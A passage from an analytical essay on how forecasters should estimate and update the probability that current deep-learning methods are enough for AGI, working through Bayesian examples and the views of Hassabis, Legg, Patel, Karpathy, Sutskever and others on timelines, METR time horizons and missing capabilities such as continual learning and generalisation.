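| 2065 | 60% | 57% | 80% × 75% = 60% | Half of 90% + half of 30% = 60% |
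| 2100 | 80% | 80% | 80% × 100% = 80% | Half of 100% + half of 60% = 80% |

In the last column, the first percentage in each row is the chance of AGI by that date if current methods are enough, and the second is the chance if they are not. The simplest model, with one branch and one number, comes within five points of the panel at every date. It leaves 20% after 2100 even though it assumes deep learning can't fail, so the panel's 20% can't be taken as the experts' probability that current methods are not enough. Some of the panel's 20% may also reflect doubt that a majority of panellists would ever agree, or that AGI would be cheap enough.

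The numbers do rule out some combinations. If p is below 80%, a new paradigm must have at least a certain chance of producing AGI by 2100, or the total could not reach 80%:

F_new(2100) ≥ (0.8 − p) / (1 − p)

With p at 70%, that minimum is 33%. It rises to 60% with p at 50%, and to 75% with p at 20%. An expert who shares the panel's dates but thinks current methods are unlikely to be enough must therefore be fairly optimistic about finding a replacement this century. The earlier dates set similar limits. Someone who gives a new paradigm no more than a 30% chance by 2065 needs a p of at least 43% to reach the panel's 60% by then.

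Fitting a standard curve to the published dates wouldn't recover p either. Grilo and Holm drew two such curves through Cotra's 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100. Both gave about 40% by 2060, though her own forecast had passed 50% in 2052. A curve that matches a forecast at two dates can therefore miss the middle by more than ten percentage points, so its shape is poor evidence about the branches that make up the forecast.

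A forecast can also be too late because the forecasters underestimate the speed of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. If the panel made the same mistake, its dates are too late, whatever its members think about current methods.

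To get at p, a survey would need to ask for two more dates, one assuming that current methods are enough and one assuming that they are not. The two-branch formula can then be solved for p:

p = [F(t) − F_new(t)] / [F_suffices(t) − F_new(t)]

If the panel had put AGI by 2065 at 80% with current methods and 20% without them, its overall 60% would imply a p of 67%. If the second answer had been 50%, the same 60% would imply a p of only 33%. Asking about several years helps check the result, since p should be the same for each. Answers of 95% and 50% for 2100 would give 67% again. The calculation divides by the difference between the two conditional answers, so when they are close together, a rounding error of a few points can change the result completely. The method therefore works best for years in which the forecasters expect the two answers to differ most.

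## How evidence changes the probability, from GPT-4 to reasoning models

For a forecaster who put p at 70% a few years ago, the fact that TAI has not arrived should lower p, and the large gains in AI capability since then should usually raise it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of each change.

### Updating on delay and on progress

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A p of 70% means odds of 70 to 30 that current methods are enough. When the forecaster gets new evidence, she multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if current methods are enough, divided by its probability if they are not.

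Suppose that TAI had a 50% chance of arriving by now if current methods are enough, and a 10% chance if it needs a new paradigm. The probability of seeing no TAI was then 50% in one branch and 90% in the other, so her odds become

(70/30) × (50/90) = 35/27

and p falls to 35/62, or about 56%. She then sees AI gain a capability that was three times as likely if current methods are enough. Her odds triple to 105/27, and p rises to 105/132, or about 80%.

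The delay multiplied her odds by 5/9. If she had also seen a capability that was 9/5 times as likely if current methods are enough as if they are not, the two updates would have cancelled and returned p to 70%. A forecaster whose p is the same as it was in 2020 may therefore still have taken the evidence since then into account.

A delay lowers p more for forecasters who expected TAI sooner. For a forecaster who expects a median wait of five years if current methods are enough and 25 years if they are not, each year without TAI lowers the odds that they are enough by about 10%. A p of 70% falls to 68% after one year and 57% after five. Cotra expected TAI much later. Her model gives a 10% chance by 2031, nearly all of it in futures where the algorithms of 2020 are enough. If TAI has not arrived by then, her 90% probability that those algorithms are enough should fall only to about 89%. The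 same delay should sharply lower the p of someone who had expected a slightly larger GPT-3 to be transformative by 2023.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the models behind the first ChatGPT, in March 2023. Public reactions were mostly about when transformative AI would arrive. In May, for example, Demis Hassabis said he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023), but he did not say whether such systems would be AGI or what methods they would use. None of the forecasters who had published a value for p seems to have revised it in response to GPT-4.

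He was more specific in February 2024, when Patel asked him in *Demis Hassabis* what the idea that scale alone produces intelligence gets right and wrong. Hassabis said that five years earlier he would have thought AI might need another algorithmic breakthrough to form abstract concepts, but large models seemed to have learned them implicitly. This is a good reason to raise p, because an insight he had thought might be missing turned out to be unnecessary. But he still called large models "probably insufficient" for AGI. He thought they lacked planning, and in particular a way to chain lines of reasoning together and search among the possibilities.

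Someone can be very impressed by a model and still doubt that its methods are enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs three abilities and gives each an independent 50% chance of emerging from scale alone. Her probability that scale is enough is then 12.5%. If one of the abilities emerges, that probability doubles to 25%, but she still expects scaling to fail.

Repeated successes can also lose their value as evidence. Suppose that in early 2023 another forecaster gives 50% to current methods being enough, 25% to a limit soon after GPT-3 and 25% to a limit much later. She thinks a model as good as GPT-4 has a 10% chance of appearing if the limit comes early and a 90% chance otherwise. Seeing GPT-4 raises her p from 50% to 64%, because it nearly rules out an early limit. Another success with the same chances raises it only to 66%, and more of them can't raise it past 67%, because they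 are as likely if the limit comes late as if current methods are enough. Her p would rise further only if AI did something she expected a late limit to prevent.

### Were larger training runs still paying off?

In late 2024 people in the industry began to argue about whether progress from larger training runs was slowing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, said that the question had puzzled him, because his company had never doubted it was seeing great improvements. He granted that the worry about running out of data was partly true, but he thought developers could get a lot more out of existing designs and data (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He has an obvious interest in this answer. Still, in an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he conceded that the returns to scaling were a bit smaller than at the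 start, though "still very substantial".

If disappointing results from a large training run are twice as likely when current methods are not enough as when they are, such results would lower a p of 70% to 54%. The ratio of two is a guess and may be too high. Developers can often forecast a model's prediction error accurately, but Hassabis told Patel that the skills people care about don't always improve as that error falls. The scaling law for prediction error can therefore hold perfectly even when the resulting model disappoints its users or is no closer to AGI.

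Weaker returns also affect when AGI arrives more directly than they affect p. If AGI needs a hundred times more computation than expected, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, it arrives a little over three years later. Current methods would still be enough, provided that someone can pay for the computation.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought it reasonably plausible that by August 2025 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, as METR measures them. This did not happen. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, but none of the several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought a very large jump. Greenblatt treated this as evidence about timelines. It is weak evidence about p, because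 until current methods reach a limit, a forecaster should expect a steady trend whether or not they are enough for transformative AI.

Faster progress can make TAI likely to arrive much sooner without changing p. Suppose a forecaster divides her 70% equally between current methods reaching TAI quickly and reaching it slowly. She thinks the chance of a year of rapid progress is 60% if they will reach it quickly, 20% if slowly, and 40% if never. After such a year, her probabilities are 52.5% for quickly, 17.5% for slowly and 30% for never, so p is still 70%. If TAI arrives within five years in all of the "quickly" cases, none of the "slowly" cases and a tenth of the "never" cases, where it requires a new paradigm, her probability of TAI within five years rises from 38% to 55.5%.

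### What reasoning models changed

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Plain scaling enlarges this stage. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or code that has to pass a test. Rewarding successful attempts can teach the model methods that no text spelled out. The finished model also writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so developers can improve its answers by spending more computation on each question, without enlarging the network. The network is usually still a transformer, and gradient descent still trains it.

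One argument for counting reasoning models as current methods is that reinforcement learning was already an old technique. DeepMind had combined it with deep networks to play Atari games more than ten years earlier. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adds that the shift to reasoning models affected a quantity that Cotra's model did not track, and was probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Patel's 2023 estimate had already allowed for models that learn from their own successful attempts, so by his definition reasoning models were current methods working as he had hoped.

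The opposite argument is that researchers noticed a gap and then filled it. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog post on whether AI has everything it needs, recalls that some people felt something more was necessary around the release of GPT-4. Reasoning models and tool use followed. The post asks where the field would be now if everyone had said three years ago that it needed nothing else. Hassabis's answer to Patel supports this reading, because seven months before o1 he named chained reasoning as something large models lacked. But o1 only partly matches what he described, since he also wanted an explicit search through many possibilities, like AlphaZero's in Go and chess.

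Both descriptions are accurate, but which one a forecaster uses can determine whether p goes up or down. In the summer of 2024, a forecaster might divide her probability among three possible answers to what AGI requires. She might then ask how likely reasoning training was to work as well as it did under each answer.

| What AGI takes | Before | Chance that reasoning training works this well | After |
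|---|---|---|---|
| The methods of early 2024 on a larger scale | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| Those methods plus reasoning training | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| A further new idea | 40% | 45% | 30% |

Her p falls from 30% to 25% if "current methods" means those of early 2024, but rises from 60% to 70% if it includes reasoning training. The chances in the third column are invented, and other people would choose different ones, but any forecaster who thought success was most likely in the middle row could also find that the first probability falls while the second rises.

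Now suppose that nobody fixed the definition of "current methods". In 2024 she says there is a 30% chance that they are enough. A year later reasoning models are ordinary technology, so she includes them and says 70%. She seems to have become much more confident in deep learning, and she may believe so herself, but only ten of the forty added points come from evidence, and the rest come from counting reasoning models as current methods.

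The problem is worse for the route claim. Leading developers now routinely use reasoning training, so the first AGI will almost certainly involve it. The probability that the methods of early 2024 will produce the first AGI on their own is therefore close to zero, even if they could have done so with enough computation. That possibility is unlikely to be tested, because no company would spend a fortune training a model without newer methods.

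### Fixing the list in advance

A forecaster can avoid this confusion by listing the methods she allows and dating the list. When a new method appears, she keeps updating her probability for the old list and starts a second estimate for a longer list that includes it. She can then report, for example, a 25% probability that the methods of early 2024 are enough and a 70% probability that those of 2025 are, so readers don't mistake the difference for a change of mind.

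A forecaster's list of current methods has to name combinations of methods as well as individual ones. Transformers, gradient descent and reinforcement learning all existed in 2020, so a list of individual methods from that year would arguably cover o1. It would also cover any future system built from the same methods. A stricter list for 2026 might allow a transformer that is trained on text, images and video, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that uses long chains of thought and ordinary software tools. A model that keeps updating its own parameters after release would fall outside that list unless the forecaster had added it beforehand.

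Todd came close to following this rule. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act in steps and use tools). He argued that all four would keep working through 2028. When he checked in October 2026, they had so far, although his numbers for AI's capabilities at the end of 2026 were too low. If he had written only that current methods would keep working, anything invented by 2028 could have counted in his favour. His list doesn't give a value for p, though, because all four drivers could keep working through 2028 without reaching AGI.

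### Hassabis's dates and Hassabis's doubts

Hassabis has often discussed both when AGI will arrive and which methods it will take, so his views on the two can be compared over time. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was three to five years away, and a year later he gave Kantrowitz a longer range. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said he expected AGI around 2030. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

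| When | His date for AGI | In calendar years | What he thought was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems" within a decade | By early 2034 | Planning, chained reasoning and search |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 | Reasoning, planning, long-term memory, inventing hypotheses |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Probably one or two big breakthroughs |
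| June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | Some extra things that the leading labs were working on |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Consistent thinking and original ideas |

Measured in calendar years, Hassabis's October 2026 forecast for AGI falls entirely within the range he gave in January 2025, so he returned to his earlier view after a more cautious spell. News reports that October instead described a forecast that kept getting shorter. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) says he held to five to ten years for a long time, then moved to three to five and finally to two to three. His caution may be partly a matter of phrasing, because in the same month that he gave the range of five to ten years, he also gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg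 interview. He told Patel that when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, they thought of it as a 20-year project, which also points to 2030.

His clearest statements on methods come from January 2026. He told Kantrowitz that it remained to be seen whether scaling existing ideas would be enough for AGI or whether it would need one or two more big innovations, and that if pushed he would choose the latter. This puts his p below 50%. He gave Bloomberg even odds that transformers alone would be enough, and said he could imagine AGI still needing one or two breakthroughs, or perhaps a few more, but fewer than five. His definition of AGI is unusually demanding because it requires a system to match the most creative people in history. He has proposed testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His p for an easier target might be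 much higher.

Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into inventing new methods, and he repeated this on DeepMind's podcast, according to a transcript from Versolexis. This split isn't a probability, because a company could sensibly divide its effort this way as a hedge whether it put p at 20% or 80%. DeepMind had hedged before. It pursued several approaches side by side and moved resources to language models once scaling began to show results, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

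He still expects to need one or two more breakthroughs, but not the same ones as before. In 2024 he thought that large models lacked chained reasoning. By January 2026 he was naming "thinking" alongside pretraining as a known technique with plenty of room to improve, and the breakthroughs he still wanted were things like continual learning and better memory. The total number needed beyond the methods of early 2024 has therefore gone up, since the field has added reasoning training and he still wants more. This means his probability that the methods of early 2024 are enough has probably fallen, even though AI was improving quickly, while his probability that the latest methods at any given time are enough has stayed roughly the same.

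The October statement does not show that p has risen. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that in the same interview, Hassabis said AGI, unlike today's models, would have to think consistently and propose original ideas. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he based the earlier date partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company. Its software is reportedly more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how the hardest proteins bind to drug-like molecules. However, a specialised chemistry system is weak evidence about which methods will produce a general one.

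A large change in dates is also hard to explain by a change in p alone. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2029 if current methods are enough and a 10% chance if they are not. With p at 50%, her total is 35%. To reach 60% by changing only p, she would have to become certain that current methods are enough. She could also reach 60% by keeping p at 50% and raising the two chances to 90% and 30%. The second explanation seems more natural for Hassabis, because his own researchers are working on the missing pieces and he can see their progress.

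In 2023, Patel put 70% on scaling and ordinary improvements reaching AGI by 2040. He was more sceptical of current training in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he argued that developers cannot automate even a single job by training a fixed set of skills into a model. He still expected AGI within a decade or two, so his confidence in the methods seems to have changed more than his timeline.

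### Legg's 65%

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has kept to much the same date for years. In February 2024, Patel recalled Legg naming 2028 as the most likely year for AGI, and thought it might be his median too. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. "Minimal AGI" is a less demanding standard than Hassabis's AGI.

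Keeping the same forecast date as time passes requires a good deal of encouraging evidence. Suppose that in early 2024 a forecaster with a median in 2028 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by November 2026 and a 25% chance of arriving between then and the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by November 2026, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 becomes 25/80, or 31%. To raise that to 65%, she needs evidence that is about four times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't. She needs less evidence if she has also switched to a definition of AGI that is easier to meet.

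Legg's estimate is more informative about p than Hassabis's, even though it is only about a date. Thirteen months is very little time for a new idea to go from discovery to a full-scale system. Setting F_suffices to 100%, its highest possible value, in the two-branch formula gives the lowest p that fits a forecast:

(F − F_new) / (1 − F_new)

If F is 65% and F_new is 10%, p must be at least 61%. F_new could be higher if a company already has the missing idea and is quietly scaling it up, and at 30% the minimum for p falls to 50%. Hassabis's timeline of two to three years leaves more time for a new idea. If he means a 50% chance of AGI by late 2029, and gives a new paradigm a 30% chance of delivering it by then, his p could be as low as 29%.

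## The debate over missing capabilities since 2025

Hassabis expects AGI within a few years even though he lists abilities that today's models lack. Other researchers think AGI is further away because of such gaps. Since 2025, researchers have argued mainly about four abilities: learning on the job, learning from few examples, generalising beyond trained tasks, and handling the physical world.

An ability that current models lack lowers the probability that current methods are enough only if transformative AI requires that ability and better versions of those methods can't supply it.

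### Learning on the job

Continual learning means improving from experience after release, as a new employee does over the first six months. Language models do this only within a session. They can use anything in their context window, the text they can process at once, but their parameters stay fixed, so they don't carry what they learned into the next session.

Patel's June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, focused on models' inability to retain what they learn from one session to the next. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rated the models five out of ten at this work. When he corrected a model halfway through an essay, its next suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. He doubted that written notes could replace it. He argued that nobody could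 learn the saxophone if each student made one attempt and was sent away, and the next student got only a page of instructions about what went wrong. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

*AGI is still a decade away*, Patel's October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares how much information a model stores from its training text and from its context window. The parameters of one version of Meta's Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. The same model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. People seem to move the day's experience from working memory into long-term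 memory when they sleep, and he sees no equivalent in language models. He suggested giving each user a small set of extra parameters that could change while the main network stayed fixed.

Greenblatt, replying to Patel, argued that the gap is one of degree. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. He thought AI does this worse because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each case, but that it is improving at both. Another commenter, who had helped write *AI 2027*, expected developers to get by at first with weekly and then daily retraining. He gave flexible learning on the job a 50% chance by the end of 2028, while Patel gave it the same chance by 2032.

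Weekly retraining is incremental by almost any definition, since it repeats gradient descent on new data. A model whose work improved lastingly after a single remark from an editor might require a new paradigm.

A real test would give a model a job for six months. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closest so far. It tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. This fits Patel's complaint that models look better on tests than in a job. But a model can fail at a job for reasons unrelated to learning, and Greenblatt thought in 2025 that other problems, such as models getting confused, limited most useful work. The result is a reason to doubt that models can already replace employees, but it should hardly change p, because it doesn't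 show whether retraining and better memory will be enough.

### Why companies train skills one at a time

By December 2025, AI companies were paying experts to write questions and buying practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without rehearsing every program they might use. If models won't soon learn this way, he argued, AGI is not imminent.

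Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why people are useful, which is that they don't need a custom training programme for each task. He argued that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, that her next task will be different, and that building all these programmes would cost more than it saved.

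Companies might find it cheaper to teach a model common skills once than to have every copy learn them separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

The spending is still weak evidence about whether current methods are enough for transformative AI. A company that thought a humanlike learner had a 50% chance of arriving within three years would still want a model with spreadsheet skills to sell in the meantime. Suppose companies had a 70% chance of spending this heavily if current methods were about to produce a humanlike learner, and a 95% chance if they were not. Seeing the spending would then lower a 60% probability of such a learner only to about 53%. That estimate also covers only the next few years, and current methods could be enough but take longer.

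Current methods could also be enough if they automate AI research and the automated researchers then find a better learning algorithm, as Kokotajlo expects. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities could do this. He adds that companies aiming only to automate AI research would not need to teach models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

Patel's first point is somewhat weaker now than when he wrote it. AI's discoveries in mathematics in 2026 show that a system can do original research without learning on the job, at least on problems that people have already stated. His doubt is still reasonable for the part of AI research that consists of working out what the problem is.

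### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. A model could keep learning after release and still be a poor substitute for an employee if it needed thousands of examples where a person needs three. This gap is the main reason Cotra doubted that short training horizons would be enough.

Yann LeCun often cites the fact that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks evolution could explain much of this, because it has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and their ancestors never needed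 either. Sutskever concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period". He believes there is a principle behind this that machines could use, but he declined to say what he thinks it is. He also said that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make people harder to match.

Karpathy explained to Patel why reinforcement learning learns little from each attempt. A model might try a maths problem a hundred times and reach the right answer in three. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had helped. Karpathy calls the usual method "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt yields a single score.

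Longer tasks make this worse. As Patel pointed out, an AI has to do two hours of computer work before anyone can tell whether it did a two-hour task correctly. This is the same issue as Cotra's horizon length, which she described five years earlier for a different kind of training. One remedy is a value function, which estimates partway through whether the task is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks anything they make possible can be done without them, only more slowly, so they would count as an incremental improvement.

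The best reply, which resembles Kokotajlo's, is that AI may not need to be sample-efficient, because a company can train a model once at great expense and run millions of copies. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before AI matches the best people at learning from few examples.

He also estimated that a brain performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If someone found the missing principle and used it to build an algorithm that learned as well as a person with the same computation, the necessary hardware would already exist. Such an algorithm would also confirm Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, to which she gave a 5% probability. It would almost certainly be a new paradigm, but TAI could follow soon after its discovery.

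François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, has done the most to turn sample efficiency into a test. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he expects AGI to combine deep learning with search over programs. Each puzzle in his original ARC test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored about 76% on this test in December 2024. Chollet has since made harder versions, including ARC-AGI-2 and one built from small games that come without instructions. Traders on Manifold expect plain transformers to do well on ARC-AGI-2.

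Success on ARC is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns they have stored. It is weaker evidence of sample efficiency, because a model that solves a puzzle from three examples may have practised in training on a vast number of similar puzzles, which the test does not count.

The gap in sample efficiency should leave p for TAI roughly where it was, because the gap is as old as deep learning, forecasters already knew about it, and progress has continued despite it. The gap should lower p more for AGI, because learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples is one of the cognitive abilities an AGI would have to match.

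### Generalising beyond trained tasks

A learner generalises well if what it learns in one setting carries over to another. Sutskever thinks poor generalisation is the deepest problem, since models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave Patel the example of a coding model that does extremely well on hard tests but introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

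He explains this by comparing the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for a hundred hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He also suspects that companies take ideas for training from the tests they want their models to do well on, so that scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere. Gary Marcus has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks are reliable only on inputs similar to their training examples, and he would add explicit symbols and rules to them.

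Karpathy had just run into the problem while writing a small, unconventional program for training chatbots. Coding models kept trying to insert a standard tool that he had deliberately replaced with his own code. He told Patel that models were not very good at "code that has never been written before", which AI research requires, and that this was part of why his timelines were longer.

People who expect ordinary engineering to close the gap can point to how quickly models have improved at software. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier doubling time of seven months (METR, 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

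Several analysts have tested how far these numbers can be trusted.

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less secure, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
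- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This flatters some of the older growth, but the rise from one hour to 27 lies entirely above the easy stretch.
- Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. On his view, a steady exponential in task length doesn't show that capability itself is growing exponentially.

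Uncertainty about today's horizon matters less than it seems. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would go from 27 hours to a 40-hour working week in about two months, to a working month in under ten months, and to a hundred years of work by late 2030. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would shift each of these dates by about four months. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small company's taxes as well as a manager could in a week, a date that looks late if task length is the only measure.

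However, doing taxes involves missing receipts and slow replies to emails, whereas METR's longest time horizons are for tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it might not extend to other work. Models did poorly on METR's more open-ended tasks, which did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, according to Newsroom America.

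### Real work inside AI companies

The strongest recent challenge to the trend comes from companies' records of their own agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend would predict for the same models. He estimated these from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as in Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

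That gap is about five doublings. If horizons in real work grew as fast as the horizons METR measures, they would be only about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that they grow much more slowly, and that the gap widened between June and October. If he is right, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

OpenAI's figures show a different trend at lower success rates. In October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the success rate fell another 11 points for eight-to-16-hour tasks, it would be 24%, about the same as in March for two-to-four-hour tasks. The length of tasks that agents complete about 24% of the time would then have doubled twice in seven months, almost exactly METR's rate. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that agents are taking on longer work about as fast as METR finds while becoming reliable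 more slowly.

Some of the agents' apparent unreliability may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as given, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Missing context could have a similar effect. An agent that doesn't know how a team works will fail at some short tasks as well as long ones, as Patel's argument about learning on the job would predict.

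On balance, the evidence since 2025 should raise the probability that current methods are enough for a target such as an automated coder. Karpathy's examples came from the kind of work on which models have improved most, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The case for raising the probability is weaker if transformative AI depends on judgement that nobody can check automatically.

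The same evidence can't show whether generalisation itself has improved, because a model that generalises well and a model trained on nearly everything get similar scores until they are tested on something new. The fix is incremental if more varied training is enough in practice, but requires a new paradigm if Sutskever is right that a principle is missing.

### The physical world

LeCun's objection to language models is that text contains too little of what people and animals know about physical things. He thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would follow from each possible action. A robot with a world model could work out that a glass pushed off a table will fall, without first pushing thousands of glasses.

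Robots are a good test of this because their hardware is no longer the main obstacle. With very little practice, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control. Patel infers that robotics is mostly an algorithms problem, and that a system that learned as people do would largely solve it. Without such a system, companies have to record people picking up dishes and folding laundry in a thousand homes.

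Karpathy and Sutskever both give a reason not to read too much into how slowly robots learn. Karpathy told Patel that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. Sutskever says robots can become dexterous with enormous amounts of practice in simulation, but that learning a new skill in the real world as fast as a person seems well out of reach. If animals start with so much built in, robots may learn slowly because they lack that head start, which makes their slowness poor evidence that AI lacks a general principle of learning. Karpathy calls pretraining on internet text "crappy evolution", because it gives a model a starting point that it could not have reached by trial and error. Pretraining on video and recorded movements might give robots a similar starting point.

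Whether any of this affects p depends on which kind of AI is the target. AI that automates AI research could be transformative without doing physical work, and the horizons that METR and OpenAI report are for work on computers. The physical gap should therefore leave p unchanged for that target. If AGI must also do physical jobs, the gap is a reason for a lower p, and the rapid progress in software does little to offset it. Collecting more recordings would be an incremental fix. LeCun's world model would be a new paradigm only if current methods are defined narrowly.

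### What the sceptics expect of deep learning

The people who stress these gaps mostly expect AI to close them within a couple of decades.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small company's taxes from start to finish | 2028 (even odds) |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 (even odds) |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that could replace an employee or intern | About 2035 |
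| Sutskever, November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |

These dates are based on little more than judgement. Karpathy said that his came from an intuition formed over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions, and that the problems felt hard but solvable. Patel's range in December still included his June date.

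None of the three has given up on deep learning. Karpathy guesses that in ten years the best AI will still be a giant neural network trained by gradient descent, because that has been true for so long. He once rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. With algorithms developed over the following 33 years, he quickly halved its error, but to go further he also needed more data and computation. Sutskever told Patel that there is "nothing deep learning can't do", but also that what companies are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out". Like LeCun, he could therefore think deep learning is much more likely to be enough for transformative AI than the methods companies use now.

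Their arguments also affect estimates of when TAI would arrive in each branch. Patel expects AGI either this decade or much later, because computation for the largest training runs has been growing more than fourfold a year and can't keep growing that fast past 2030. If he is right, F_suffices in the two-branch formula would rise steeply until about 2030 and slowly afterwards.

Sutskever is more hopeful about finding new ideas. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he compares to about two of today's. Testing an idea usually takes far less computation than building the best possible product from it. He thinks the field is short of ideas rather than computation, because the success of scaling led every company to do the same thing. That supports Alexander's view that a stall would speed up the search for new ones.

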